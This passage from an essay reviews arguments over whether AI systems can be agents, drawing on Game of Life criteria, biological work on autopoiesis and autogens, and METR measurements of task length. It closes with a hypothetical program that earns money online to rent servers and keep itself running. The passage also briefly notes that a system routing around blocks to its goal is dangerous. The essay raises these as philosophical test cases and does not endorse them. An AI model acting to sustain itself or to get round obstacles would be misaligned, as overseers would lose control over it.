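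Flint's criterion is also difficult to apply, because it is unclear what counts as a disturbance. Any finite pattern is unaffected by a few stray cells that are placed far away and die out by themselves, so if adding such cells counts, every finite pattern is an optimising system. The block is a borderline case. It stays where it is, like a bottle cap on a table, but it also regrows a missing cell, so it returns to its target from at least a few other states. Applying the criterion therefore requires deciding how many such states are enough.

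Kenton and colleagues also object that the criterion doesn't show which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested looking for systems that can be redirected to a new target. But a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders, is easy to redirect, since rotating it a quarter turn sends its gliders to a different part of the grid. By Kenton and colleagues' own test, neither the glider nor the eater is an agent, because neither can learn that its behaviour has new consequences.

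### Borrowed goals

Biologists who deny that AI systems are agents usually accept that such systems can behave like agents. Their objection is about where a system's goals come from and what happens when it fails to reach them.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an organism's first goal is to continue existing, a goal nobody gave it. Because an organism has to keep making itself, some things around it are food and others are poison. A program's objective, data and computing environment all come from people, even when the objective is as broad as continuing a piece of text. In Jaeger's view, even a program that is free to choose among tasks always acts on behalf of somebody else.

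Jaeger grants that a program can imitate autopoiesis, as cellular automata and the lambda calculus have shown. But he sides with Rosen in the computability dispute and doubts that any such imitation could be complete. He gives more weight to the separation between software and hardware, which engineers maintain so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because it uses its genes to make the enzymes that read them. These enzymes also have to fold into the right shape. No gene encodes that shape, and the folding happens only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

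He adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and they must identify their own problems, while a program operates in a "small world" of well-defined data. He concludes from this that programs will never match the general intelligence of humans. This conclusion is about ability, and one could reject it while accepting everything he says about how cells are made.

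*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* distinguishes *agentic* systems, which give the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, from *agential* systems, which are fully autonomous and produce and maintain themselves. Programs built on language models are agentic. The review considers organisms "arguably" the only agential systems at present, but doesn't rule out artificial ones.

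The most careful version of the biological objection is about reinforcement learning. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, write that when an engineer supplies the reward, the program's normativity "is borrowed, not generated". Rewarding the program for curiosity doesn't change this, because an engineer chose that reward too. Hamidi and Deacon agree that animals also inherit their goals. An animal seeks food because its body has to keep certain quantities within limits set by evolution. But they don't treat evolution as the original source of goals, because natural selection has no goals of its own and can't begin until there are things that survive and reproduce.

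They end the regress with a hypothetical chemical system called an *autogen*, which couples two processes. In one, a set of catalysts speed up one another's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Each process would bring itself to an end if left alone, because the catalysts would use up their materials and drift apart, and assembly would stop once the container formed. When coupled, they sustain each other, because the catalysts make the container's molecules and the container keeps the catalysts close enough to work. If the container breaks, the catalysts can rebuild it. The system can succeed or fail at persisting, and no engineer or earlier process set that standard.

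This improves on Jaeger's argument, because the source of a goal is a poor guide to whose goal it is. People get many of their aims from parents and teachers, and the aims are still theirs. The autogen's important feature is that it exists only as long as it keeps succeeding, which is the precariousness Di Paolo asked for. A bacterium also falls apart if it never finds food, whereas a Go network is the same file even after losing every game.

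Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a reward can represent a survival constraint. Suppose that a foraging trip brings an animal 10 units of food at a 2% risk of death, that hiding brings nothing at no risk, and that the animal can tolerate an average risk of at most 1%. Its best policy is to forage half the time. Under a fixed reward, foraging can be better than hiding, worse, or equally good, but an even mixture can't be better than both. Each agent in Orseau and colleagues' calculation maximises a single reward at a time, so the calculation would classify many of this animal's choices as mistakes or as choices between equally good options.

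Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, add that an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular materials it is made of. An AI system can't make its own hardware. They also ask whether the system or its creator would judge if its actions had succeeded. They hold that only cells show even minimal agency of their own, and that a machine's apparent agency belongs to the people who built it.

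### Whether function is enough

One reply is that agency doesn't require metabolism. Tomczyk observes that the three conditions of 2009 don't mention being alive. She argues that a person closely coupled to a smartphone or a computer program can form a single agent with it, and that some groups of people are agents, although neither the pair nor the group is a living thing. She suggests that an artificial autonomous system, if anybody ever makes one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. But she also says that the living members of her example systems enable them to meet the conditions, so the examples show only that an agent can have nonliving parts, not that it can exist without living ones.

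For many purposes, though, what a system is made of doesn't matter. Kenton and colleagues want to identify agents because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may be dangerous. A program that finds a new way to reach its goal whenever somebody blocks the old one is a problem even if it doesn't produce its own components, but a definition based on self-production would miss it.

AI systems can also do more and more on their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, and has found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is growing rapidly. This counts against predictions that programs would remain narrow tools. It doesn't settle whether an agent must produce and maintain itself, because a model can finish a very long task without maintaining any of the hardware it runs on.

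A different reply is that biologists disagree about what organisms have that machines supposedly lack. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) describes a dispute over a 2025 article by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who called biological agency "a concept without a research program". DiFrisco accepts that a hare's behaviour has goals, but attributes them to natural selection. He thinks the idea that the hare devises its own goals can't be tested unless the hare could report its mental states. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticised, answers that agency is a physical outcome of natural processes and that researchers can test for it.

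If DiFrisco is right, nobody can show that a hare has this kind of agency or that software lacks it. But his criticism doesn't affect the narrower claim about self-maintenance, which experiments can test.

That leaves the possibility of building a machine that does maintain itself. Hamidi and Deacon's work supports this reply more than it supports the biological objection. Because an autogen is a mechanism rather than a lucky accident, they expect it could arise more than once, "whether engineered or rediscovered by natural selection", and in materials other than the original chemistry. They admit that they haven't shown how this would work in a brain. Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anybody ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory, so his objection applies to present computers, not to everything people might make. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not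 Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, rejects a sharp division between living things and machines. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon should think of your body as a machine and a psychotherapist should not.

A program that earned money online and used it to rent its own servers would be a harder case than any these papers discuss. It would act to keep itself running, and it would stop if it could not pay for the servers. It would depend on people to make and repair them, but animals also depend on plants to make their food. Unlike an animal that starves, the program could be restarted a year later, because any saved copy would remain intact after the money ran out.
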